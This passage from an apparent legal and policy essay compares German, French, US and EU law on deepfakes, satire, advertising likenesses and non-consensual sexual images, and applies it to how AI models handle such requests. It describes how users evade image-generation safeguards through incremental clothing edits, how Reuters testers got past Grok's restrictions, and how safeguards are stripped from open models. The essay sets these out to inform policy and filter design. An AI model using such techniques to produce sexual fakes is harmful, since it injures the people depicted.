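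The sponsors answer that they have already made the necessary concessions. Coons called the bill a "real compromise", and *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, points to a new procedure for users whose posts a platform has removed by mistake. The procedure is demanding because the user has to sign a statement in front of a notary and then wait at least 14 days, by which time most political jokes are out of date. The penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false takedown notice may protect satirists better.

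Performers argue more simply that a convincing copy can take their work and make them appear to say things they never said. Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, reports that more than 16,000 people signed an open letter from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supporting the bill. The performers' argument strongly supports covering replicas that replace a performance, but it offers much less support for making satirists prove that their jokes serve the public interest.

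### California's election laws and *Kohls v. Bonta*

Courts have tested a similar approach in elections. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice made Kamala Harris appear to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". He had labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label. California passed two laws on election deepfakes that September. Kohls challenged them in court, as did the satirical website *The Babylon Bee* and the social networks X and Rumble.

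One of the laws, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue over it. The term meant digital content that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record", the judge explains in a passage quoted by HLLI, the law firm that represented Kohls. Satire was exempt if it carried a label.

Mendez (2025) struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections but found that it could have protected them while restricting speech less. The label was part of the problem because it forced satirists to speak and would "kill the joke", a phrase Bloomberg Law used in its headline, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). He had already blocked the other law, AB 2655, which required platforms to remove or label such content. He based that decision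 on section 230, and according to Legal Newsline, the decision protected only X and Rumble and left the free speech question open. California appealed in September 2025, and according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, both sides had filed briefs by March 2026.

A French court could order a notice on Sarkozy's doll, but an American court would not let California require one from Kohls. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so an AI company may label every realistic parody it produces. But Mendez's objection still matters in practice, because a label can spoil a joke that depends on a straight face, and a satirist making that kind of joke will use another tool.

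### Novels, role-play and invented quotations

Most of these disputes concern pictures and sound, but a language model can just as easily write made-up stories about a real person. Fiction is not a complete defence in any of the three countries. In 1998 Mathieu Lindon published a French novel in which characters call the far-right politician Jean-Marie Le Pen the "chief of a gang of killers". French courts convicted Lindon and his publisher of defamation, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the convictions in 2007.

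Under the *Esra* formula, a German novelist reduces the legal risk by changing more about the real person, but American novelists face almost the reverse. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a Californian court upheld a libel verdict for a psychologist who ran nude group therapy. A novelist who had attended his sessions gave her fictional therapist a different name, build and hairstyle, and had him behave much worse. People who knew the psychologist still recognised him, so the invented misconduct counted as false statements about him. In California, changes reduce the risk only if they make the person unrecognisable, because otherwise each unflattering change may be another falsehood.

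A model that helps with a novel can satisfy both rules by changing the identifying details before it writes. Suppose a user wants to write about his divorce and supplies his ex-wife's name, her job at the town's only pharmacy and her miscarriage. The model can write the story with a new name, profession and town. It should explain why it made these changes, and insist on them more firmly as the scenes become more intimate. It doesn't need the same caution when a thriller shows a prime minister losing an election.

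Invented quotations do more harm than most other inventions, because readers take quotation marks to mean that the person really said the words. In a 1980 case brought by the novelist Heinrich Böll, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that a critic who quotes someone calls that person as a witness against himself. A false quotation therefore injures the personality right more than a harsh opinion does. In *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991), the US Supreme Court let a psychoanalyst sue over altered quotations if the changes materially affected his meaning. It added that readers of a docudrama or historical novel may understand that the dialogue isn't verbatim.

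In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* advertised "the first interview" with Michael Schumacher, the racing driver, who had not appeared in public since a brain injury in 2013. The magazine disclosed only at the end of the article that an AI chatbot had written his answers. The publisher dismissed the editor and paid the family €200,000. A model asked for such an interview should refuse or make the invention unmistakable in the answers themselves, since a disclosure at the end is easy to miss or remove. A mock interview with Schumacher's car would deceive nobody, but his family might well find it cruel.

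In role-play, the user knows that the other party is a model. A student can practise for a debate against an imitation of a living senator, and a woman can rehearse a difficult conversation with her father. The NO FAKES bill wouldn't apply to either, because it covers only voices and visual likenesses. The risk grows as the conversation continues. The imitated senator may start by defending his farm policy and confess to a crime forty messages later, and a screenshot of the confession would leave out the earlier context. The model should keep to positions the person has taken in public, treat intimate or criminal revelations as it would in any other text, and step out of the role if the user seems to take the answers as real.

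An AI model should be more careful with characters that other people can find and talk to. In 2024 Drew Crecente discovered a public chatbot that used the name and school photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who was murdered in 2006. The bot contained no satire or story, so the arguments for artistic freedom did not apply to it.

### Whether a model can recognise satire

A model can look for signs in the request and doesn't have to decide whether a joke is funny, in good taste or in the public interest. Courts disagree about those questions, and a company has no better claim to answer them.

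| What to look at | Suggests satire | Suggests something else |
|---|---|---|
| Message | An opinion about the person's public conduct | A claim that the person did a specific thing |
| Scene | Impossible or openly exaggerated | Ordinary enough to have happened |
| Form | Cartoon, verse or sketch | Imitation of a photograph, recording or official statement |
| Target | Someone with a public role, mocked in that role | A private person, or a famous one's intimate life |
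| User's aim | To amuse or criticise | To make people believe it |

The method from the Strauß case helps to apply the first row. The model puts the image's message into one plain sentence and checks whether that sentence is an opinion or a factual claim. A cartoon of the finance minister being eaten by her tax form means that her reform is too complicated, which is an opinion. A photograph-like picture of her taking an envelope from a lobbyist means that she accepts bribes, which is a factual claim even if the picture is called satire. A distortion of a real photograph doesn't count as caricature if it is too subtle for viewers to see, as the German courts recognised in the dispute over a photomontage of the Telekom executive Ron Sommer.

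An AI model should therefore give little weight to the word "satire" in a prompt. It also should not count the word's absence against the user, since few people who ask for a cartoon of their president say that it is satire.

Deadpan satire such as *The Onion* looks just like a news report, so a model that judged it by form alone would block it. Readers can usually recognise the joke from the content. For example, nobody will believe that a minister has abolished Tuesdays to balance the budget. But if the user asks for a report that she has resigned, with a plausible reason and a real news agency's layout, readers couldn't tell that it was a joke. The model can offer to make the reason absurd.

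A model will still make mistakes. It may miss irony that depends on last night's television, or mistake a local politician's actual proposal for an exaggeration. When it is unsure about a drawing or plainly comic text that mocks someone powerful, it should decide in the user's favour, because the person mocked can reply and a wrong refusal silences criticism. When it is unsure about a joke about a classmate, it should refuse, because she has no public conduct to criticise and has to sit in class with the people laughing at the picture.

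## Advertising and sexual images

News value, a person's public role or satire can justify many pictures made without that person's consent. These reasons seldom justify an advertisement and almost never justify a realistic sexual image, so both usually require consent. Without it, an advertiser takes something the person could have sold or refused to sell, and a sexual image degrades the person even if nobody would have paid to use their likeness.

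### Advertising in the United States

Section 3344 of California's Civil Code applies to anyone who knowingly and without consent uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on goods or to advertise them. The person whose identity is used can claim $750 or the actual loss, whichever is greater, as well as the profits from the use. The $750 minimum helps people whose faces have no market value. The section exempts news, sports broadcasts and political campaigns.

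California's likeness statute covers only a person's own voice, so Bette Midler had to rely on the state's common law when she sued Ford for imitating hers. Tennessee's 2024 law on AI imitation, the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security), also covers simulations of a voice, provided that listeners can readily identify whose it is. Record companies can also sue under the Act on behalf of artists under exclusive contract to them.

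American courts award damages for more than lost fees in these cases. The snack company Frito-Lay hired someone to imitate the singer Tom Waits's gravelly voice in a Doritos commercial, although Waits had publicly refused to make commercials. A jury awarded him $100,000 for the value of his services, $200,000 for the injury to his feelings and $2 million in punitive damages. A federal appeals court upheld those awards in 1992.

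For an AI model, a company's own message is a better sign of advertising than the presence of a product. In 1997 *Los Angeles Magazine* used a computer to put Dustin Hoffman's head, from a still of the film *Tootsie*, on the body of a model in a designer gown. A trial judge awarded him $3 million, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2001 because the fashion feature did more than propose a sale. Michael Jordan sued a supermarket chain that had congratulated him in a magazine on entering the basketball Hall of Fame. The page offered nothing for sale, but it carried the chain's logo and slogan, and in 2014 another appeals court treated it as advertising.

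### When news takes the whole act

In 1972 Hugo Zacchini was performing as a human cannonball at a county fair in Burton, Ohio. A reporter filmed him against his wishes, and a local television station showed the entire 15-second act on the news. The commentary was friendly and, according to the script quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.*, told viewers that "you really need to see it in person". Ohio's highest court ruled for the station because the press could report on matters of legitimate public interest.

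The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1977 by five votes to four. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co*, the majority held that the First Amendment did not protect the broadcast of a performer's entire act. People who have seen a whole act at home have less reason to buy a ticket. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, arguing that the broadcast was an ordinary news item and that stations afraid of being sued would show less film.

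Powell had a point, since the report may well have sold tickets, and Zacchini still had to prove a loss. But the ruling is narrow enough to be useful. A drawing of a man flying out of a cannon does not replace the act, but a full-length video of a comedian's current routine might replace the routine, even if the user calls it news. *Zacchini* is weaker support for a claim over a routine the comedian never performed, because the station had broadcast a real act.

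### The German licence fee and a minister's resignation

German courts award a licence fee for unauthorised advertising under the law of unjust enrichment. The advertiser has used something that belonged to someone else and cannot return that use, so it has to pay what the use was worth.

Oskar Lafontaine relied on this rule after he resigned as finance minister and chairman of the Social Democrats on 11 March 1999. Ten days later, the leasing arm of the car-hire firm Sixt began running newspaper advertisements that showed portraits of 16 members of the government, with Lafontaine's crossed out. According to the caption, which the law professor Ehmann quotes, Sixt also leased cars for employees on probation. Lafontaine demanded 250,000 marks, and the lower courts awarded him €100,000.

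Sixt argued that the minister pictured in its advertisement could not have sold his picture because the constitution bars ministers from other paid work. The Bundesgerichtshof (2006) rejected this argument because an advertiser who uses a face shows that the face is worth something. It still dismissed the minister's claim because the advertisement also made an ironic comment on his short time in office, so it could rely on the exception for contemporary history. That exception does not cover advertisements that serve only to sell.

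Several facts helped Sixt. Nobody would have thought that Lafontaine recommended its cars, and the firm was not trying to profit from his popularity. His portrait was neutral and the same size as the others. The judges also found that the advertisement affected only the financial side of his personality right, not his dignity. A joke about his marriage or a humiliating photograph might have changed the result. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights accepted similar German rulings on cigarette advertisements that made fun of Ernst August von Hannover and the pop producer Dieter Bohlen.

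An American court might have been less tolerant of Sixt's joke. The First Amendment protects advertising less than other speech, and the joke would probably count as advertising, since even a supermarket's tribute to Michael Jordan did.

### A dubbing voice on YouTube

In 2025 Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, sued a YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers who had used an AI imitation of his voice to narrate two videos mocking the government. IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* reports that the YouTuber said the software had suggested the AI voice and that he had the right to use it because he had bought it, particularly for satire.

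The Berlin Regional Court ruled for Lehmann under the general personality right. How the voice was produced did not matter. The court asked whether a significant part of the audience would assume that Lehmann had agreed to the narration, and cited comments under the videos from viewers who thought the voice was his. Neither video disclosed that the voice was artificial.

The judges then weighed Lehmann's interests against artistic freedom and freedom of opinion. Even if the videos were satirical, they did not satirise Lehmann, and the YouTuber could have paid for a licence. Each video ended with a link to his online shop, which sold T-shirts with the slogan "Woke Zero". The court concluded that he had used the voice mainly to attract viewers and customers, and it gave weight to the risk that people would associate Lehmann with the channel's right-wing politics. It started from a price of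 €1,800 for limited use and raised this to €2,000 per video, given the size of the channel, the unlimited use and Lehmann's distinctive voice.

The Lehmann ruling is a first-instance decision, and its commercial reasoning could also count against professional satirists who sell T-shirts and newspapers that sell subscriptions beside their cartoons. The better reason is that Lehmann had nothing to do with the joke. The YouTuber could have criticised the government in any voice, whereas Sixt needed Lafontaine's face because he was the one who had resigned.

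The case should also worry companies that offer ready-made voices. A customer who picks a voice from a menu usually can't tell whether it imitates a real actor. The company can find out, and should do so before it sells the voice.

### Commercial value in France

French courts let people control the commercial value of their likeness mainly through Article 9 of the Civil Code and ordinary contracts. In 2008 the Cour de cassation held that a contract over a person's picture falls under Article 9 and freedom of contract, not the detailed rules for transferring copyright.

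In 1975 a Paris court ruled in favor of the actor Claude Piéplu over an advertisement that imitated his distinctive voice. The court held that people can forbid imitations likely to cause confusion or other harm. A well-known person who wins such a case can claim compensation for the lost fee as well as for distress.

### What a model can tell about an advertisement

A model can easily recognise an advertisement when a request puts a logo, price or slogan beside a real person's face, or has a cloned voice read out a shop's special offers. But a user can ask for an actress holding an unmarked bottle and add the label later. The model should therefore treat a realistic picture in which a real person presents a product to the viewer as an advertisement, even without a brand. This doesn't include a picture of a footballer drinking from a bottle during a match, because he isn't presenting the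 bottle to the viewer.

Applying the Sixt exception also requires checking whether the joke is about the person's own public conduct and whether anyone could mistake it for an endorsement.

| Request, without a record of consent | Result |
|---|---|
| An actress holds up a named perfume | Refuse |
| A cloned actor's voice reads political satire for a channel that sells merchandise | Refuse |
| A car-hire firm jokes about a minister's resignation | Allow as a drawing |
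| A cover for a biography shows its subject | Allow |
| A baker wants her own face on a poster for her bakery | Ask her to enrol her face first |

The third row is debatable because the law differs between countries. Allowing a drawing seems right, since it does the minister little harm and the advertiser still has to decide whether to publish it. The company should warn the advertiser that the joke may be unlawful in other countries. Requiring proof inconveniences the baker, who is probably telling the truth, but a rival could upload the same photograph. A short live recording would confirm whether her claim is true.

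### Intimacy in German and French law

German courts divide a person's life into spheres with different levels of protection. The social sphere includes what people do in public, the private sphere includes home and family, and the intimate sphere covers sexuality and nakedness. Courts do not weigh the core of the intimate sphere against press freedom, so public curiosity cannot make a nude picture of an official lawful.

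In 2015 the Federal Court of Justice applied this idea to unpublished pictures. A photographer had made intimate pictures and videos of his lover with her consent. After they separated, the court ordered him to delete them because keeping them gave him power over her, and her consent had lasted only as long as the relationship. He could keep the everyday photographs. The case matters for AI models because the court found an injury without any publication and treated even genuine consent as temporary.

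German law offers several claims to a person depicted in a generated nude, even though the image reveals nothing about their real body. DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026) explains that section 22 of the KUG also applies to recognisable AI-generated pictures, and that victims of particularly serious violations may receive damages. Criminal offences such as insult can also apply. In July 2026 Germany was still considering a separate offence for making or distributing realistic fakes without consent.

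In May 2024, the French parliament added Article 226-8-1 to the Penal Code because the older ban on "revenge porn" did not cover artificial material. According to Hogan Lovells' *France prohibits non-consensual deep fakes*, the new law punishes anyone who shares AI-generated sexual images or audio of a person without their consent, even if the material is obviously fake. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of €60,000, or three years and €75,000 if the offender shares the material publicly online. Like the general French offence for fabricated images, the law doesn't clearly cover a user who keeps the picture private.

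### The American duty to remove

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. It also requires online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a procedure for these requests. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement, and victims can't sue a platform under the Act.

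The deadline matters because an image can spread through a school in an afternoon. But a person has to find the picture before she can report it, and by then other people have seen it. The duty also applies mainly to services that host users' content, so a company whose model returns a picture privately to one user may have nothing to take down.

Critics object that the removal rules contain no exceptions for protected speech and may encourage censorship. Goodyear reports that many observers think the law is probably unconstitutional for this reason. He prefers copyright-style procedures, which let the person who posted the material send a counter-notice. A counter-notice would help someone whose lawful picture a platform removed by mistake, but it would work badly for a picture that really is a sexual fake if the picture went back online during the dispute.

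### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok on X. Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that within days people were using it to make realistic sexualised pictures of real women and girls. They could do this in a public reply to a photograph the woman had posted herself.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images on X in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced on X in that time. A picture alone can't show whether the person in it consented, so the three million figure is not a count of victims.

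The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) refers to thousands of nude images. That is much smaller than the figure for "sexualised" images, which also includes people in underwear or tiny bikinis.

X first limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, on 9 January 2026. This reduced the number of people who could abuse the tool, but it meant X was charging for access to it. Five days later X announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after these announcements still obtained sexualised pictures, even when they told it that the people shown had not agreed.

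Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In January, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI. The European Commission's spokesperson called the pictures "appalling" and "clearly illegal", and later that month the Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act. These authorities relied mostly on laws about platforms and illegal content, but the EU's next step was a rule for the generators themselves.

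### What the EU ban covers

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

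The ban is not limited to apps built for undressing people. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it applies to a provider in either of two situations:

- the provider intends the system to produce such material;
- the system foreseeably and repeatably produces it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse.

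The second situation covers general chatbots and image generators. The regulation lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse reports, but doesn't prescribe a particular mix. The test is whether the safeguards reflect the state of the art and demonstrably work, given the tricks users can be expected to try. A system can therefore comply even if someone occasionally gets past its filters. A provider that does nothing about repeated user reports of the same trick will have trouble defending itself.

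*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains that someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version. The ban also covers deployers who use a system to make sexualised deepfakes. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would fall under national criminal law instead.

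The EU prohibition does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, or realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are covered. A picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini would therefore fall outside it, though the prohibition might apply to one in a thong, because exposed buttocks count as intimate. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* reports a similar concern about AI pictures that show Muslim women without their hijabs. A company that copied the EU definition into its policy would permit much of what caused the outcry over Grok.

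Enforcement is uneven so far. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, enforces the ban and has received more than 40 new staff positions. The day before the ban began, The Brussels Times reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework. The Commission has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading.

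Much of the trade in sexual deepfakes takes place on small, often offshore websites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 such sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men to sexual deepfakes. Only eight of these 50 members, all women, were shown in manipulated pictures that were still online. Pages about another 22 members placed their portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing tool.

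### Why it is wrong when nobody is fooled

Laws against sexual deepfakes usually cover labelled ones too, even though most objections to fakes concern deception, which a label can often prevent. In *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel asks what injury these laws are meant to prevent. Jacob Noti-Victor outlines Sobel's argument in a review for Jotwell, an online law journal.

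Sobel compares the new laws against pornographic uses of a person's likeness with older claims and finds that none fits well. Defamation requires a false statement that people could take as fact. Some privacy claims require the disclosure of something true. The right of publicity mostly concerns commercial use, and the related claim of appropriation generally requires some advantage to the defendant. He concludes that the new laws punish an especially offensive kind of appropriation, in which someone takes control of another person's realistic likeness and uses it for pornography. The person depicted loses that control whether or not viewers believe the image is real.

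He explains the difference with two terms from semiotics, the study of signs. An index, such as a photograph, points to something that happened, while an icon, such as a drawing, only resembles its subject. An openly fake nude is an icon, however realistic it looks, so it must be wrong for some reason other than giving false evidence.

This account explains why a label doesn't help, but it also raises a serious free-speech objection to the laws. If the injury lies in offensiveness, the state is punishing expression because of its content. American courts generally refuse to punish written sexual fantasies about real people, even disturbing ones, and Sobel asks what separates those from a labelled deepfake. One possible answer is that realistic pictures do more harm. Courts seem to have accepted a similar argument for pictures altered to make real children appear sexual, but Sobel does not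 claim to have settled the question for adults.

The objection is strongest against criminal laws with vague limits and much weaker against a private company's refusal to make the picture, which suppresses very little political speech. For example, a cartoonist who wants to mock a coalition can still draw the two party leaders in bed together with the blanket up to their chins. For private people, the policy should be stricter than the EU ban and also cover sexual cartoons and explicit stories, because these can humiliate a classmate even when they are not realistic.

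### What a model can detect in a sexual request

A model receives the uploaded photograph and the instruction, and a second system can check the resulting image. Sexual images are therefore easier to detect than advertisements, since nudity is visible in the picture while a commercial purpose may not be. Users try to avoid the obvious words. They may ask for wet clothes, a transparent dress or a smaller bikini, then repeat the edit until little clothing is left. Köver notes that people can get around OpenAI's and Google's blocks.

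Under the EU regulation, an edit to an existing intimate picture counts as manipulation only if it increases the exposure or changes the sexual activity. This test works better than a list of forbidden words. A filter could compare each result with the first photograph in the conversation and block it if the person shows more of their body. For real people, the company should extend the test to underwear and revealing swimwear. A woman could still brighten a beach photograph of herself, because the edit doesn't change her swimsuit.

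The wider test would wrongly block some useful requests. A clothing shop may want to let customers see themselves in a swimsuit, but the model can't distinguish a customer's selfie from a photograph of her neighbour. The shop could require customers to take the picture live in its app. Doctors who simulate the result of breast surgery need a medical product, and the regulation allows one.

Identity is harder to detect than nudity. If a user describes an unnamed neighbour from memory, the model may produce a nude that resembles her without anyone at the company knowing. The model can refuse if the user mentions that she is real. It should also refuse any sexual picture of someone who might be a child, regardless of consent.

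### Whether anyone can verify consent to a sexual image

The EU requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. If a provider intends its system to make intimate pictures of real people, the EU expects it to collect that consent reliably and be able to demonstrate it. A specialised service could meet part of this standard by checking an adult's identity document, matching it to a live recording of their face, showing them a description of the exact picture and asking for their agreement each time.

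These steps would keep out a stranger with a stolen photograph, but they would not show that the person agreed freely. A woman could read the required sentence aloud while a violent partner stands behind the camera, and the recording would look valid. She may also agree willingly and regret it a month later, after the picture has left the service. Under the German ruling on the former lovers, she might be able to make her partner delete his copy, but she would have to know who else has one.

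A general-purpose model should therefore not rely on consent to a realistic sexual image of a real person. It should refuse even if the user claims to be the person shown, since adults who want a nude picture of themselves can take one with a camera. A specialised service might reasonably accept more risk for enrolled adults who depict only themselves, but it should ask for their consent again for every picture, since consent to one nude does not cover the next.

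## Realistic fabrication and the effect of a label

A sexual fake injures the person shown even if everybody knows it is fake. Many other fakes, such as a forged recording of a bank manager telling customers to withdraw their savings, do harm mainly because people believe them. German, French and American law all treat these fakes much like false statements, and tend to excuse them if viewers can tell they aren't real. An AI company might therefore be tempted to allow any realistic picture that carries a label.

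### A stretched face in a satirical picture

In 2000, a German magazine illustrated an article about Deutsche Telekom's finances with a man in a business suit sitting on a large, crumbling magenta "T". The picture combined the head of Ron Sommer, the company's chairman, with someone else's body. According to the full ruling in his case, BVerfG (2005), Sommer said the magazine had made his face longer, his cheeks and chin fleshier and his skin paler, and had set his head so low that his neck looked short and thick. The publisher admitted only to stretching the head by about 5 per cent, for technical reasons.

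Two lower courts ruled for Sommer, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled against him. It thought judges had to consider a satirical picture as a whole, and that no reader expects realism from a man on a giant letter. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2005) overturned that decision. It accepted that freedom of opinion covered the montage's message that Sommer sat unconcerned on top of his company's problems. But the head looked like an ordinary photograph and showed no sign that anyone had changed the features. People assume a photograph shows what a person really looks like. If that assumption is wrong, the picture makes a false claim of fact, and readers who can't see the change can't discount it as satire.

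The judges added that it makes no difference whether the editor meant well or whether the change flatters the person. They exempted only changes that come from reproducing a photograph and don't affect its content.

The ruling is weaker authority on the facts than on the principle. The lower courts had not settled how far the magazine had altered Sommer's face or whether readers could notice, so the Constitutional Court sent the case back. It also left open whether the changes would be too trivial to matter if people could detect them only by closely comparing the montage with the original photograph.

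The magazine started with a photograph of Sommer, whereas an image model often redraws the whole face and may narrow the nose or add ten years without being asked. Read literally, the ruling would cover many realistic AI pictures that people share without the subject's consent, including flattering ones, though the possible exception for trivial changes would presumably exempt most of them.

A drafter can still take a practical rule from the case, which is to judge each realistic part of a picture separately. If a user asks for a picture of a health minister riding a giant snail, nobody will think the snail is real, but people may well think the minister really has the bloodshot eyes and sallow skin that the model has given him. The model can avoid this by drawing the whole scene as a cartoon, or by exaggerating the face enough that anyone can see it is a joke. The same applies to an animated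 film in which the minister slurs his words in a realistic clone of his voice.

### The French offence, element by element

Article 226-8 of the French Penal Code originally covered only a "montage" of a person's words or image. In a written question to the justice minister from the parliament of 1997 to 2002, the deputy Warsmann, in *atteintes à la représentation de la personne*, already complained that this word did not fit digital images, which people process rather than assemble. Legal scholars later raised a similar doubt about AI, as Hogan Lovells explains, and it mattered because French courts must read criminal laws narrowly. Parliament settled the point in May 2024 by adding generated content to the article. A prosecutor now has to prove five things:

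1. **Someone passed the content on.** One recipient is enough, and the means do not matter.
2. **The content is a montage, or an algorithm generated it.** This can include pictures altered with editing software that uses no AI.
3. **It represents a person's image or words.** The article covers visual and sound content, so a cloned voice counts, while an invented quotation in a plain text probably does not.
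4. **The person did not consent.**
5. **The artificial origin is neither obvious nor expressly mentioned.** Either one is enough to avoid liability.

The word "obvious" will cause the most argument, and French courts still have to work out how to apply it. Hogan Lovells gives the picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket as an example of a deepfake. Some people thought it was plainly absurd, but many others took it for a photograph. The article's test of obviousness also covers only the *origin* of the content. A video may have the glossy look of AI and still persuade viewers that it reconstructs a real event.

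The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a fine of €15,000, or two years and €45,000 if the offender publishes the fake online. The lower maximum applies to fakes sent by email or private message. The Ministère de la Justice's *Présentation des dispositions de droit pénal issues de la loi n° 2024-449* (2024), a circular to French courts, adds that judges can suspend the account used for the offence for up to six months, or a year for repeat offenders. A platform that fails to block the account risks a fine of €75,000.

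According to the Ministère de la Justice's *L'appréhension judiciaire de la lutte contre les manipulations de l'information* (2026), an offence committed online against someone who lives in France counts as committed in France. A user in Texas who posts an unlabelled fake of a pharmacist in Lyon could therefore be prosecuted in France.

The French offence requires no harm. A fake that shows the pharmacist winning a marathon she never ran is still an offence, even if it brings her customers. Italy, by contrast, made harm a requirement in 2025. Article 612-quater of the Italian Criminal Code, in Benabou's translation, punishes anyone who causes a person "unjust harm" by spreading AI-falsified images, videos or voices without consent, if these could mislead people about their authenticity. The penalty is one to five years in prison. Prosecutors usually need a complaint from the victim, but can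 act without one if, for example, the victim is incapable because of age or illness.

The Italian harm requirement makes sense in criminal law because it keeps harmless pranks out of court. It would be hard for a model to apply, though, because the harm usually comes after publication and depends on who sees the fake. The French test suits a model better, since the system largely controls how realistic a picture looks and can add a label itself. It can therefore check both before returning the picture.

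### Defamation and false light in the United States

American law has no general federal offence of this kind, so people usually have to sue under state law. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that injures someone's reputation. Officials and public figures must also prove "actual malice", the standard at issue in *Gertz*, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

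That standard gives little protection to the maker of a fake video, who knows it is false. The maker is more likely to argue that nobody would take the video as fact, which is how *Hustler* defeated Jerry Falwell's libel claim. A clear label supports that argument. People who later share the video may honestly believe it is real, and a politician would struggle to win against them.

A second claim, false light, covers publicity that gives a false impression of someone that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, even if it does not injure the person's reputation. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), a reporter visited the family of a man killed in a bridge collapse. The man's widow, Margaret Cantrell, was not at home, but the article described her as wearing the same "mask of non-expression" as at the funeral. The US Supreme Court restored a jury's verdict for her because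 the reporter must have known that she was not there.

The facts of *Cantrell* resemble what image models do, because a model has to invent an expression for every face it draws. But a wrong expression isn't always unlawful. The article as a whole misrepresented a grieving family, whereas a slightly stern look on a senator would hardly count as highly offensive. Several states, including New York, Texas, Florida and Minnesota, don't recognise false light, partly because it overlaps with defamation and could restrict speech that defamation law permits.

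### The EU's duty to disclose and Germany's proposed offence

The EU's AI Act mainly addresses deception by requiring disclosure. It defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles a real person, thing, place or event and that people would wrongly take to be genuine. A fake photograph of an empty bridge on fire can therefore be a deepfake, even though it violates nobody's right to their likeness.

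Under Article 50 of the Act, providers must mark what their systems generate in a machine-readable form. Deployers, who use a system professionally, must tell people that a deepfake is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, they can disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for instance in a film's credits. Deployers must also disclose when text that informs the public about matters of public interest was written by AI, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

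These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market, the EU's amendment of July 2026 gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Purely private users aren't deployers, so a man who fools his friends with a fake video of a colleague has no duty under Article 50, though he could still commit the French offence.

Germany has no comparable criminal offence yet. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states in federal legislation, proposed one in 2024 and again in 2025 as section 201b of the Criminal Code. It would punish anyone who violates another person's personality right by giving a third party computer-made or altered content that looks or sounds like a genuine recording of that person. The maximum would be two years in prison, or five if the offender publishes the content or it concerns the most intimate part of someone's life.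 The proposal has an exception for overriding legitimate interests such as art, research and news reporting.

In October 2026 the federal cabinet approved a wider bill on digital violence, according to the Bundesregierung's *Kabinett beschließt besseren Schutz vor digitaler Gewalt* (2026). The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had added offences for fake accounts and for accessing videos of rape, and a right to have criminal content deleted. Critics were still not satisfied, as Köver's *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden* (2026) reports. Cabinet approval only starts the parliamentary procedure, and the final text may differ from the Bundesrat's. A company should treat section 201b as a sign of where German law is heading, and rely for now on the KUG, the general personality right and the *Sommer* ruling.

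The rules differ most in what they require besides a convincing fake, and in whether the person's consent settles the matter.

| Rule | Is harm required? | If the person consented | If everyone sees a clear label |
|---|---|---|---|
| German personality right after *Sommer* | No | No claim | No false claim of fact, though other injuries remain |
| French Article 226-8 | No | No offence | No offence |
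| Italian Article 612-quater | Yes | No offence | Probably no offence |
| US defamation | Yes, to reputation | Usually no claim | Usually no claim |
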